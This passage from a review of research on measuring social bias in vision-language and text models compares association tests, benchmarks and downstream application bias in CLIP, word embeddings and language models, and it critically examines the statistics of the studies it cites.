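"Criminal" was a very common label in this test. With ViT-B/16 and LAION-400M, it accounted for 66% of the probability for Black faces, 52% for Latino faces, 37% for White faces and 24% for Asian faces. The test materials may partly explain this, because a front-facing portrait of somebody with a blank expression looks rather like a mugshot, and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". But these explanations apply to everyone in the database, so they don't easily explain the differences between the groups.

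White faces received crime-related labels at a higher rate than Black faces in OpenAI's audit, but at a lower rate in Birhane and colleagues' audit. The two audits used different models, photographs and labels. Birhane and colleagues' list leaves out "white man" and "Black man", so every face has the same harmless alternative. They acknowledge that changing the labels, the word for the harmless option or the model could easily reverse their results. They still argue that a harmful effect of scale was hard to avoid with standard choices, although their own results for the smaller models are an exception.

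### Skew by gender and race

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared the two LAION datasets using ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 models. It used FairFace and PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The labels concerned crime, communion (roughly, warmth) and agency (roughly, competence and assertiveness).

Their score, which they call Max Skew, is the relative difference between two groups' rates. It differs from the Max Skew that Berg and colleagues used. If CLIP labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, the score is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race, they averaged the score over all pairs of groups. The crime scores were as follows.

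| Score | Photographs | ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew | FairFace | 0.45 | 1.07 | 2.18 | 2.65 |
| Gender skew | PATA | 1.86 | 1.98 | 3.10 | 1.24 |
| Race skew | FairFace | 1.64 | 1.30 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Race skew | PATA | 0.69 | 1.34 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Six of the eight scores rose with the larger dataset. Of the communion and agency scores, eight rose and eight fell. Al Sahili and colleagues' results therefore contradict their statement that every measure of bias got worse. The results provide some evidence that the larger dataset made crime labels more uneven, especially by race in the larger model, but no evidence that it increased bias in general.

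A relative difference can also be large when few faces get the label. On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 13% of the faces as criminals, with a gender skew of 0.23. The same design trained on LAION-400M labelled only 3%, with a skew of 2.18. If half the faces are women and the score covers only the crime labels, the gap between the genders is about 3 percentage points in both cases. Someone worried about false accusations would probably prefer the LAION-400M model despite its higher skew, because it labels far fewer faces as criminals.

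The paper's title sums up its main conclusion, that the source of the data matters more than its quantity. Across the 24 comparisons in the paper's results, changing from OpenAI's data to LAION-400M moved the score up or down by 0.64 on average, while changing from LAION-400M to LAION-2B moved it by 0.40. This difference fits the inversion counts. But changing from the smaller model to the larger one moved the score by 0.70, so the evidence doesn't single out data as the main cause.

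Berg and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that more training data goes with less gender bias. They compared much smaller datasets, though, and none from LAION. Among models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, MaxSkew was 0.292 with 5.6 million pairs, 0.259 with 15 million and 0.233 with OpenAI's 400 million. This means one gender's share of the top results fell from about 67% to 63%. The three datasets come from different sources, and the smallest includes video. Model design mattered about as much as data, since the four OpenAI models ranged from 0.185 to 0.233 with the same training data. These results don't cover the range between 400 million and 2 billion pairs.

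### Which disagreements are real?

The fall in sexual images and the rise in "criminal" labels come from models of different sizes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The inversions used ViT-B/16, and in ViT-B models Birhane and colleagues also found less bias with the larger dataset. The rise in "criminal" labels was in ViT-L/14, which Kazemi and colleagues didn't invert. Even in one model, sexual images of women could become rarer while "criminal" labels for Black men became more common, for example if the training data contained less pornography and more crime reporting.

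Both numbers fell for ViT-B, but this agreement is also weak support for the two methods, because one number measures the sexualisation of celebrities and the other measures the labels on men's portraits.

The two studies disagree more genuinely about how often large models use crime labels. Birhane and colleagues found that with the larger dataset, ViT-L/14 became 37.5% more likely to choose "criminal", on average across all groups. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the share of faces given a crime label stayed at 3% on FairFace and fell from 8% to 7% on PATA. Both teams used publicly released OpenCLIP models of the same design, so the results most likely differ because the photographs and labels did. Both studies found that the larger dataset made ViT-L/14 treat racial groups more unevenly.

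The effect of more training data on gender skew in crime labels also depends on the benchmark. With the larger dataset, ViT-L/14's skew rises from 2.18 to 2.65 on FairFace but falls from 3.10 to 1.24 on PATA. Since one method can give opposite results with different photographs, a disagreement between two methods isn't strong evidence that they measure different things.

Association tests and benchmarks also seem to conflict over filtered training data. Ghate and colleagues found the highest association scores, indicating the most bias, in models trained on data that neural networks had filtered for quality. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether 194 models could recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group for which it was least accurate,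 typically blond men. DFN-5B, one of the filtered datasets, had the highest average score of any dataset, at 86.2%, and so looked the least biased.

Both scores depend partly on the general quality of the model, which could explain the conflict. Association scores on the control tests rise with accuracy, and accuracy for the worst-served group rises when a model improves for everyone. If accuracy for two groups rises from 70% and 80% to 85% and 95%, the worst-group score rises by 15 points, but the gap is still 10 points. The worst-group test also concerns hair colour, so it can show that CLIP uses gender as a shortcut but not that it links a gender with crime or low status.

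Sarridis and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.57 between dataset size and this worst-group accuracy, which seems to support Berg and colleagues. Ghate and colleagues, however, found a small positive association between dataset size and bias across 131 models. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, compared 43 CLIP models with people in the snap judgements they make about strangers' faces, such as who looks trustworthy. The larger the training dataset, the more closely the structure of the models' judgements resembled the structure of people's. These findings are compatible, because a model trained on more data could get better at recognising blond men and also learn more of the prejudices in its captions.

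None of these studies ran inversions, association tests and benchmarks all on the same models. Berg and colleagues came closest. They ran an association test, MaxSkew and the misclassification test on OpenAI's CLIP, but no inversions.

OpenCLIP has already released ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models trained on each of the two LAION datasets, so researchers could compare the three methods directly by applying them all to one kind of bias, such as the sexualisation of women. They would measure whether photographs of women are closer to sexual words than photographs of men are, how often each gender gets a sexual label, and how often inversions of women's and men's names trigger a filter. If the methods still ranked the six models differently, the disagreement could no longer come from measuring different kinds of bias, such as sexual images with one method and crime labels with another.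 Attributing a change in bias to the amount of data would also require several training runs on each dataset, with the same filter and the same length of training.

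## Text embeddings: association scores and bias in applications

Even if association tests, benchmarks and inversions all ranked the CLIP models in the same order, the ranking might not predict harm in the systems people use. Researchers have studied this problem longest in text embeddings. Word embeddings take little compute to train, so a team can train many, build an application on each, and check whether the embeddings with the worst association scores produce the most biased applications.

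### Hundreds of models and no consistent correlation

The best-known study of this kind is *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and four colleagues. Researchers who lowered an embedding's score on WEAT, the word association test, had usually assumed that applications built on the embedding would become fairer.

To test this, the team needed embeddings with many different levels of bias. They trained embeddings with word2vec, which learns one vector per word, and fastText, which also learns vectors for fragments of words. They then raised or lowered the bias by editing either the training text or the finished vectors. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the text weakens the stereotype, and removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Editing the vectors meant pushing "she" and "housekeeper"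 apart or pulling them together.

The researchers trained an application on each embedding, for hundreds of models in total. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, and they tested it on WinoBias, whose sentences either fit or reverse stereotypes about jobs. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For these, the researchers compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged) between tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women.

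WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias on WinoBias for word2vec embeddings, but no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. For Spanish hate speech, they had no positive correlation overall with bias against women or migrants.

In the scatter plot of recall for English hate speech, each dot is one embedding, with its WEAT score on the vertical axis and the gap in recall between tweets aimed at men and at women on the horizontal axis. The dots form a tall, narrow band because the WEAT scores varied widely while the gap hardly changed. There is no trend across all the embeddings, but a higher WEAT score went with a higher gap among those with edited vectors and a lower gap among those made from edited text. Reducing the WEAT score could therefore have moved the gap in either direction, depending on the method.

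The difference in precision between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women also depended on the embedding algorithm. With unedited fastText embeddings, precision was 10 percentage points higher for tweets aimed at men. With unedited word2vec embeddings trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones. The existing Spanish version of WEAT was a literal translation, and nearly all its nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, so the test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new word lists to fix this, but they had fewer data points than in English and found it harder to change the bias of the embeddings.

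They advised researchers to stop using WEAT to measure progress in reducing bias, and to test applications directly. This is sensible advice, but the study doesn't show that embeddings have no influence on applications. Each plot had at most about 22 dots, and with 20 dots a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker relationship.

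### Testing for the same bias in both places

A more important objection is that the two scores usually measured different biases. The WEAT tests measured whether male terms were closer than female terms to words about careers, mathematics or science. WinoBias is about particular jobs, such as physician and secretary. An embedding could associate men with algebra without associating them with medicine.

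Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from WinoBias. They compared stereotypically male and female jobs by their closeness to "he" and "him" and to "she" and "her". Spearman's correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the original word lists. The new lists worked as well for fastText as for word2vec, so the word fragments that Goldfarb-Tarrant's team had suspected of distorting the results were probably not the main problem.

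But these correlations are close to a best case. To vary the bias, Katô and Miyao edited the associations of these same jobs and pronouns, along with similar words, so each edit was likely to affect both scores. For the comparison with the original lists, they used embeddings edited with a different set of words, so both the test words and the embeddings changed. The experiment doesn't show whether WEAT predicts differences that nobody created on purpose, which a company choosing between ready-made embeddings would want to know.

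The pronoun system was still biased when the WEAT score was zero, with a WinoBias gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. This may be because the system learns stereotypes from its own training text as well as from the embeddings.

Matching the words helped much less with hate speech. Katô and Miyao picked out words typical of hateful tweets and words typical of each group, but the twelve correlations ranged only from −0.23 to 0.33, and one was significant. They suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech, whereas WEAT considers words in isolation.

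There may still be a small effect. If words typical of African-American English lie closer to hateful words, a detector should wrongly flag more harmless tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision, but it should also miss fewer hateful ones, which raises recall. The same reasoning applies to gender. All eight correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision or recall have the sign this reasoning predicts, but they are not independent, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

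Newer language models give a word a different embedding in each sentence, which makes associations harder to measure. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that intrinsic measures for such models are often incompatible with one another, and that changing the template sentences alone can make them so. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compares intrinsic measures with bias in applications across 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and finds few significant positive correlations.

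They also found that correlations were generally stronger when the association test and the application measure covered the same kind of bias. Their association test used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the application measures concerned toxic language. When they switched to toxic and non-toxic words, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and the other stayed the same. For gender, the correlation with the toxicity of text the models generated rose from 0.21 to 0.91. That result rests on only 12 models, because the other seven were not suited to generating text, and many of the other correlations were still not significant.

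A test matched to one harm can predict a similar harm poorly. For racial groups, the test with pleasant and unpleasant words correlated at 0.67 with how positive the generated text was. When the test used toxic words, the correlation fell to −0.18. Association tests may each be useful only for particular applications.

### The application's own training data

A language model usually needs further training for a specific application, and it can learn stereotypes then as well as in its original training. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two sources in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They started with RoBERTa, which had already been trained on a large body of text, and trained it further for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's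 discussion pages.

Before this further training, they changed RoBERTa's biases by adding random noise to its word embeddings, applying a debiasing method at various strengths, or replacing all its learnt weights with random numbers. They measured its original bias by how much more probability it assigned to "she" than to "he" in sentences about each occupation, rather than by comparing cosines.

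The changes made little difference to the finished occupation classifier. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's biography if the surgeon was a man, no matter how strongly the researchers applied the bias-removal method. Starting the model from random numbers lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. That model had learned no earlier stereotypes, so its bias must have come from the biographies. For toxic comments, the random changes slightly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

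Steed and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between RoBERTa's original bias and the bias of the occupation classifier. They attribute most of it to similar stereotypes in RoBERTa's internet training text and the biographies. An association score can therefore predict bias in an application without causing it, and in that case lowering the score won't reduce the application's bias.

The researchers balanced the second dataset by using equal numbers of men's and women's biographies for each occupation, but this made almost no difference to the model that started from RoBERTa. They point out that resampling doesn't change the sentences in the biographies. For example, biographies of female surgeons may be worded differently from those of male surgeons, and having equal numbers wouldn't remove this difference.

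Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2026). They trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used the models to make predictions about people's credit, income and employment. In most settings, the predictions became fairer without becoming significantly less accurate. The two studies differ in models, tasks and methods, so it's hard to say why their results differ. One plausible reason is that Arzaghi and colleagues tested decisions about money and work, the same subjects as the stereotypes they had removed.

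### When the application searches by embedding

Some applications, such as retrieval-augmented generation, use embeddings more directly. A program embeds the user's question, finds the document with the most similar embedding, and passes that document to a language model, which writes the answer. The embedding model therefore determines which document the language model receives.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, trained 120 versions of an embedding model, half to vary its gender bias and half to vary its political bias. For gender, they used questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" A score of −1 means that every answer was a man and +1 that every answer was a woman. They combined 20 of the versions with each of six language models, and the bias of the whole system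 rose in a straight line with the bias of the embedding model:

system bias = s × embedding model's bias + language model's own bias + noise

Here s measures how strongly the language model follows the retrieved document. Suppose that s is 0.6 and the language model's own bias is −0.5. Ignoring the noise, a neutral embedding model would leave the system at −0.5, and an embedding model with a bias of about +0.83 would bring it to zero. In the experiments, too, the embedding model usually had to lean the opposite way from the language model to make the system neutral, so a developer who aimed for a score of zero in the embedding model would usually have ended up with a biased system.

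Kim and colleagues' study is the clearest evidence that bias in an embedding model can affect an application, but it doesn't make WEAT more credible. They measured the model's bias from the documents it retrieved, which also depend on the collection being searched, rather than inferring its behavior in searches from the distances between words.

### From associations to decisions in language models

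Language models add a further complication because they can encode a stereotype without expressing it in their answers. Most people now prompt these models without training them further, so no second dataset overwrites the original biases. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether biases persist when a model is given instructions, in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave WinoBias sentences to four models. They first compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers, then asked it to choose between those answers in a multiple-choice question. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male.

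Across occupations, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model, but the amount of bias could still change a lot. A simple prompt reduced the average gap for the larger of two Llama 3 models from 22% to 10%, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same.

The very high correlation partly reflects the design. Sivakumar and colleagues gave the model the same sentences in two formats, which is closer to repeating a test than to predicting how an application will behave. They reasonably used one score for both stages, because they attributed earlier conflicting results to mismatched measures.

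Scores on one bias test can fail to predict scores on a more realistic one. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares three short artificial tests of gender and occupation with three longer tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. Across seven models, the model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was the least biased in the longer tasks only as often as chance would predict. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports a somewhat more hopeful result, that associations elicited by prompts correlate with a model's decisions better than bias in embeddings does.

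Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether models' associations with names carry over into their decisions, using Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. Eight language models first estimated how likely people with each surname were to have attended a prestigious university or an elite school. The models then scored applicants for things like jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants differed only in name.

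Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, giving upper-class surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common surnames. Yet its scores for applicants with upper-class and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but was the only model with a statistically significant, though tiny, preference for upper-class applicants. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and preference was 0.20.

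With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which rules out very little. There was also little difference between the two groups to predict, because five models treated them almost equally and the others did not consistently favor either one. There is firmer evidence that a model can have a strong association that does not affect its results when the input includes clear information about qualifications.

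This may not carry over to embedding models. A language model can associate a surname with wealth without using that association in its answer. A program that ranks CVs by how similar their embeddings are to a job description has no separate step for excluding the association, so if the surname affects the similarity, it affects the ranking.

### Tests of output also disagree

Tests of what models produce have problems similar to those of internal measures. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten output tests of gender bias about occupations on the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large. Eight tests detected bias. The other two found almost none, because the models had mostly learnt to give neutral answers to direct questions about stereotypes.

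The eight tests did not agree on which models were the most biased. Kendall's W, which measures agreement and is 1 if all the tests rank the models identically, was 0.07, slightly below the average of 0.12 for random rankings. The table gives three models' scores on three of the tests. Positive scores favour men or fit the usual stereotype, and negative scores favour women.

| Model | Writing descriptions of people | WinoBias | Choosing whom to hire |
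|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large was the most biased model on WinoBias and the least biased in a hiring test, where models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates. Most models preferred women in the hiring test but tended to follow gender stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different things.

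Some of the disagreement comes from defining "most biased" as furthest from zero in either direction. On that definition, the published scores give a Spearman correlation of about −0.61 between WinoBias and the hiring test, so models that rank as more biased on one tend to rank as less biased on the other. If the models are instead ranked from most favourable to women to most favourable to men, the correlation is about +0.54. Neither correlation is significant with nine models (Claude Sonnet 4 is excluded because it refused to choose whom to hire). Still, the two tests may roughly match in which models lean more towards men, but differ in where neutral lies. Across all eight tests, keeping the direction of bias raised W to 0.21, just short of significance.

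The tests were also short, with 12 to 40 questions each, so chance had a large effect. One check is to split a test in half and see whether both halves rank the models the same way. After a correction for length, reliability was highest for WinoBias, at 0.57, and close to zero for several other tests. When the researchers added six weaker models, which differed more from the others, some tests became more reliable, but the tests still didn't agree with one another.

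The model's settings also affect the results. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, the share of negative sentences it generated from the same prompts rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

A measure therefore isn't reliable just because it examines output, and this applies to counts of men and women in generated pictures as much as to text. But output is what people receive, so a bias found there is a bias in the product, at least for the task tested. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking models this similar with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 hiring questions instead of 12, or about 248 written descriptions instead of 40. Longer tests would reduce the noise, but a company would still have to decide whether it cares more about how a model describes people or about whom it hires.

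## Two studies of CLIP downstream with opposite results

Applications use CLIP in two main ways. Photo search compares CLIP's embeddings directly, with no further training. A system that writes captions or answers questions about pictures usually feeds CLIP's output into a language model, and its developers have to train a link between the two. Two studies from 2025 tested whether bias in CLIP carries over to these applications. The study of search found strong correlations in almost all cases, while the study of captions and answers found no significant ones.

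### From a face to 500 words

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) studied search with two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and with BLIP-2, a later model that combines an image encoder with a language model. The study covered six social groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. Kshitish Ghate also led the study of 131 CLIP models.

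One experiment uses 1,000 faces of Black women and 20,000 English words that people have rated for pleasantness. Each word goes into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". Each face then gets an association score, based on the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words:

score = (mean cosine with the pleasant words − mean cosine with the unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all 50 cosines

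If a face has a mean cosine of 0.21 with the pleasant words and 0.22 with the unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation is 0.02, its score is −0.5. This score can be calculated for a single face, whereas the effect size d compares two groups.

For the search, the model ranks all 20,000 sentences by their cosine similarity to the face, and the researchers average the pleasantness ratings of the top 500. A face that retrieves many words like "rude" and "abusive" gets a low average. They then calculate Spearman's correlation between the association scores and these averages over all 1,000 faces. The average correlation for this experiment across all groups and models was 0.81.

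Some other experiments reversed the search, using a label such as "Black woman" to retrieve pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Others counted how many faces from each group a word retrieved. The mean of all 114 correlations was 0.83. Of these, 42 were baselines that measured accurate retrieval rather than bias, such as whether a picture of roses retrieved pleasant words. Without them, the mean is about 0.82.

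The researchers made the 1,000 women's faces by using an image generator to blend pairs of portraits from the same group. Their source, the Chicago Face Database, has only 597 portraits. About 100 photographs of Black men, for example, yielded some 5,000 blends, from which they drew 1,000. Reusing photographs doesn't bias the correlations in any obvious direction, but it makes them less certain than they would be with 1,000 different women.

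### Why a high correlation is partly built in

The association score and the search result both depend on the cosines between one face and the same collection of sentences. The score uses 50 of the sentences, and the search uses the 500 closest. The 50 can make up at most a tenth of the search results, so direct overlap is a small part of the problem. But pleasant words tend to have similar embeddings, so a face close to the top 25 will probably be close to many others too.

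This is like comparing students' marks on 50 exam questions with their marks on the whole exam. A high correlation shows that the exam is consistent but is weak evidence of how the students will do in a job.

The overlap is much greater in the experiment where photographs retrieve labels for social groups. Each group has 864 label sentences, and the association score uses 840 of them. For Black women, the score measures how close a photograph is to their labels compared with everyone's labels, and the search result is their share of the 500 closest labels. The two measurements are nearly the same, and their average correlation was 0.91.

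A low bias score does not guarantee balanced search results, because a search, like inversion, depends on the closest matches rather than the average. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) describes a method that altered CLIP's embeddings until, for most search queries, the average cosine similarities of different groups no longer differed significantly, but the search results were not always the most balanced. Suppose two groups both have an average similarity of 0.25 to a query, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. If the similarities are normally distributed and the search returns everything above 0.28, it will return 0.13% of the first group and 6.7% of the second, a share about 50 times as large.

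Ghate and colleagues argue that the result isn't trivial, because the correlations wouldn't differ between groups if a shared embedding space guaranteed it. When labels retrieved faces with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. When labels retrieved pleasant or unpleasant photographs, it was 0.86 for White women, 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. They suggest that some groups are mentioned more often or more distinctively than others in the training data.

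This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the correlation is entirely automatic, but it doesn't show how much of it is. The baselines are more informative. For pleasant and unpleasant photographs and words that were not chosen to represent social groups, the average correlation was 0.84 in one direction and 0.87 in the other. The corresponding correlations for social groups were 0.81 and 0.78. The association score therefore predicts which faces retrieve unpleasant words about as well as it predicts that roses retrieve pleasant ones. (The baselines used only the most pleasant and most unpleasant items, which tends to raise a correlation.)

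The differences between groups may also come from the wording of the labels rather than from the training data. The labels combine words for race with words for gender, and the words for White people include "englishman" and "englishmen". The labels for White women therefore seem to include phrases like "englishmen daughter", which could easily make the results for that group less consistent.

### Differences within a group and between groups

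Each correlation covers only one group. Among Black women's faces, those with lower association scores retrieved less pleasant words. This doesn't show that Black women's faces retrieved less pleasant words than White women's faces, which is what most people would mean by a biased search.

The groups' average association scores did differ, ranging from −1.43 for Black women to 1.21 for Asian women. These are z-scores, so they show how each group compares with the others but not how large the differences are in the embeddings. The most direct way to test whether the differences carry over to search results would be to compare the average results for the six groups.

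Ghate and colleagues also conclude that larger and more accurate models pass on more bias. For White women's faces, the correlation was 0.78 with ViT-B/32 and 0.88 with ViT-L/14. But two sizes of CLIP are not enough to establish a trend, and a higher correlation doesn't mean more bias. The larger model's cosines may just be less noisy, which would make any two measurements based on them agree more closely.

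Evidence from a larger set of models is mixed. Sarridis and colleagues found that models with more parameters tended to recognise hair colour better in the group they performed worst on, with a correlation of 0.48. But larger models often differ in their training data too. In 26 comparisons where only the size differed, the larger model did worse in 16, and performance fell by about half a percentage point on average.

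### Ten CLIP models and one language model

Ramos and colleagues asked whether a more biased CLIP leads to a more biased application. They first measured bias in 29 publicly available CLIP models, using MaxSkew and a version of the recall gap. The models differed in design, amount of training data and length of training.

They first checked whether a model's bias is the same across different kinds of photographs. They sorted 4,614 pictures of people into clusters of similar images and ranked the models by their bias on each cluster. The table shows the Spearman correlations between these rankings and the ranking for all the pictures together.

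| Cluster | Gender bias | Skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

With 29 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so only the watermarked photographs gave a clear match. One model had the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection but the highest on pictures with guitars.

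Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because clusters could be as small as 100 photographs. If a cluster contained 50 men and 50 women, and a model found the right caption for 70% of each on average, chance would produce a gap with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The results are still a reason to be careful with a single bias score, because the least biased model on a general collection may not be the least biased on a company's archive of concert photographs.

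For the main experiment, Ramos and colleagues chose ten of the models with similar accuracy, between 60% and 65%, but different levels of bias. Matching accuracy was sensible because many bias measures partly reflect a model's general quality. They joined each CLIP model to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, through a connector, a small network that converts CLIP's output into input Phi-3 can use. They trained only the connector and kept the weights of CLIP and Phi-3 fixed. All ten connectors were trained on the same data, first 558,000 captioned images and then questions and instructions about images.

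The finished systems could describe pictures and answer questions about them. The researchers measured whether the systems did this equally well for men and women and for people with lighter and darker skin, and whether their descriptions and answers exaggerated stereotypes in the data. Comparing each measure of CLIP's bias with each relevant measure of the finished system's bias gave 28 correlations across the ten systems.

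None of the 28 correlations was significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. This is weak evidence of a relationship, since 28 independent tests would have about an 82% chance of producing at least one p-value that low even if no real relationships existed. The direction of the bias didn't carry over reliably either. If a CLIP model worked better for lighter-skinned people, the system built on it might answer questions better for darker-skinned people.

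### What ten models can detect

With ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. Even if it were 0.8, the result would still fall short of significance about one time in five.

Measurement noise makes a correlation even harder to detect. If both bias measures have a reliability of 0.6 and the underlying biases correlate at 0.8, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.48. The mismatch between clusters suggests that the scores for CLIP may well be this noisy.

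The 28 results are more informative together than individually. If all the true correlations were 0.5, about eight of the 28 should have been significant, but none was, and most of the observed correlations were weak. The tests share the same ten systems, so they are far from independent, but the pattern still makes it unlikely that transfer is strong for every kind of bias. Moderate transfer for some kinds remains possible.

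An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 would require about 30 systems. Building systems with all 29 CLIP models would have come close, but the models would then have differed more in accuracy, and the researchers would have had to account for that in the analysis.

### Did the ten systems become alike?

Ramos and colleagues think the connector explains the lack of correlation. Phi-3 is frozen, so every connector has to translate CLIP's output into the same fixed space. They argue that with enough training, the ten systems represent images in nearly the same way, and that the remaining differences in bias are random variation.

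They tested this by comparing how each model arranges the same photographs. For each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of photographs, which gives about 10.6 million numbers for the full collection. They then compared these lists of numbers between models, again with cosine similarity. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training the connectors to 0.994 afterwards, with an increase for every pair of models.

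This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The cosine of two lists of positive numbers can be close to 1 even when the lists have no relationship. If two unrelated lists have the same mean m and the same standard deviation s, their expected cosine is about

m² / (m² + s²)

This comes to 0.940 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.126, and to 0.994 with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The connectors could therefore have produced the reported rise by increasing the measured similarity between all photographs, without making the ten systems more consistent about which photographs are similar. A correlation coefficient would avoid this problem because it subtracts the mean from each list.

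Even if the convergence is real, two systems could be 0.994 similar overall and still differ in how they treat women, because gender may account for only a small part of how a model arranges photographs. A more direct test would be to train several connectors for the same CLIP model from different random starting points. If bias varied as much among these systems as among the original ten, the choice of CLIP would probably make little difference to it.

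Another, simpler explanation for the missing correlations is that the researchers may have measured biases that never entered the finished systems. MaxSkew and the recall gap both compare images with text, so they depend on both of CLIP's encoders. The finished systems use Phi-3 instead of CLIP's text encoder, and they take the image encoder's output from before its last layer.

Another possibility is that the language model contributes most of the bias. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) describes an experiment that retrained one part of a model at a time to reduce its gender bias. In CLIP, retraining the image encoder alone eliminated the measured gender gap. In PaliGemma 2, which joins an image encoder to a language model, retraining the text side reduced the gap to 0.01. If Phi-3 is the main source of bias in the ten systems, their bias should be similar whichever CLIP they use.

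Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, found that an association can be present inside a vision-language system without appearing in its answers. They showed four systems more than 800 pictures of people at work whose gender was impossible to see, and asked whether each person was male or female. The systems answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers. Yet in the middle layers of the systems' language models, the representations of these pictures were closer to female words than to male ones. This association faded or reversed in the last layers.

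The researchers also changed these middle layers directly. Adding a "female" direction switched a male answer to female, while adding a random direction did not, so the associations probably affect the answers. The study didn't compare different versions of CLIP, and some of the associations may arise in the language model rather than the image encoder. But its findings are another reason bias in an encoder may be a poor guide to what a system writes, even if the connector preserves that bias.

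None of these explanations shows that Ramos and colleagues are right to call CLIP's bias "largely irrelevant" to the finished system. If all ten CLIP models contain the same stereotype to a similar degree, all ten systems could inherit it, and a correlation across them would not reveal it.

### Earlier evidence on fine-tuning

Earlier studies had also found that further training can weaken the link. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) worked with LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, three families of models that process images and text together. They trained the models further on captions without gendered words, such as "A person walking their dog" instead of "A woman walking her dog", and then fine-tuned them for particular tasks such as answering questions.

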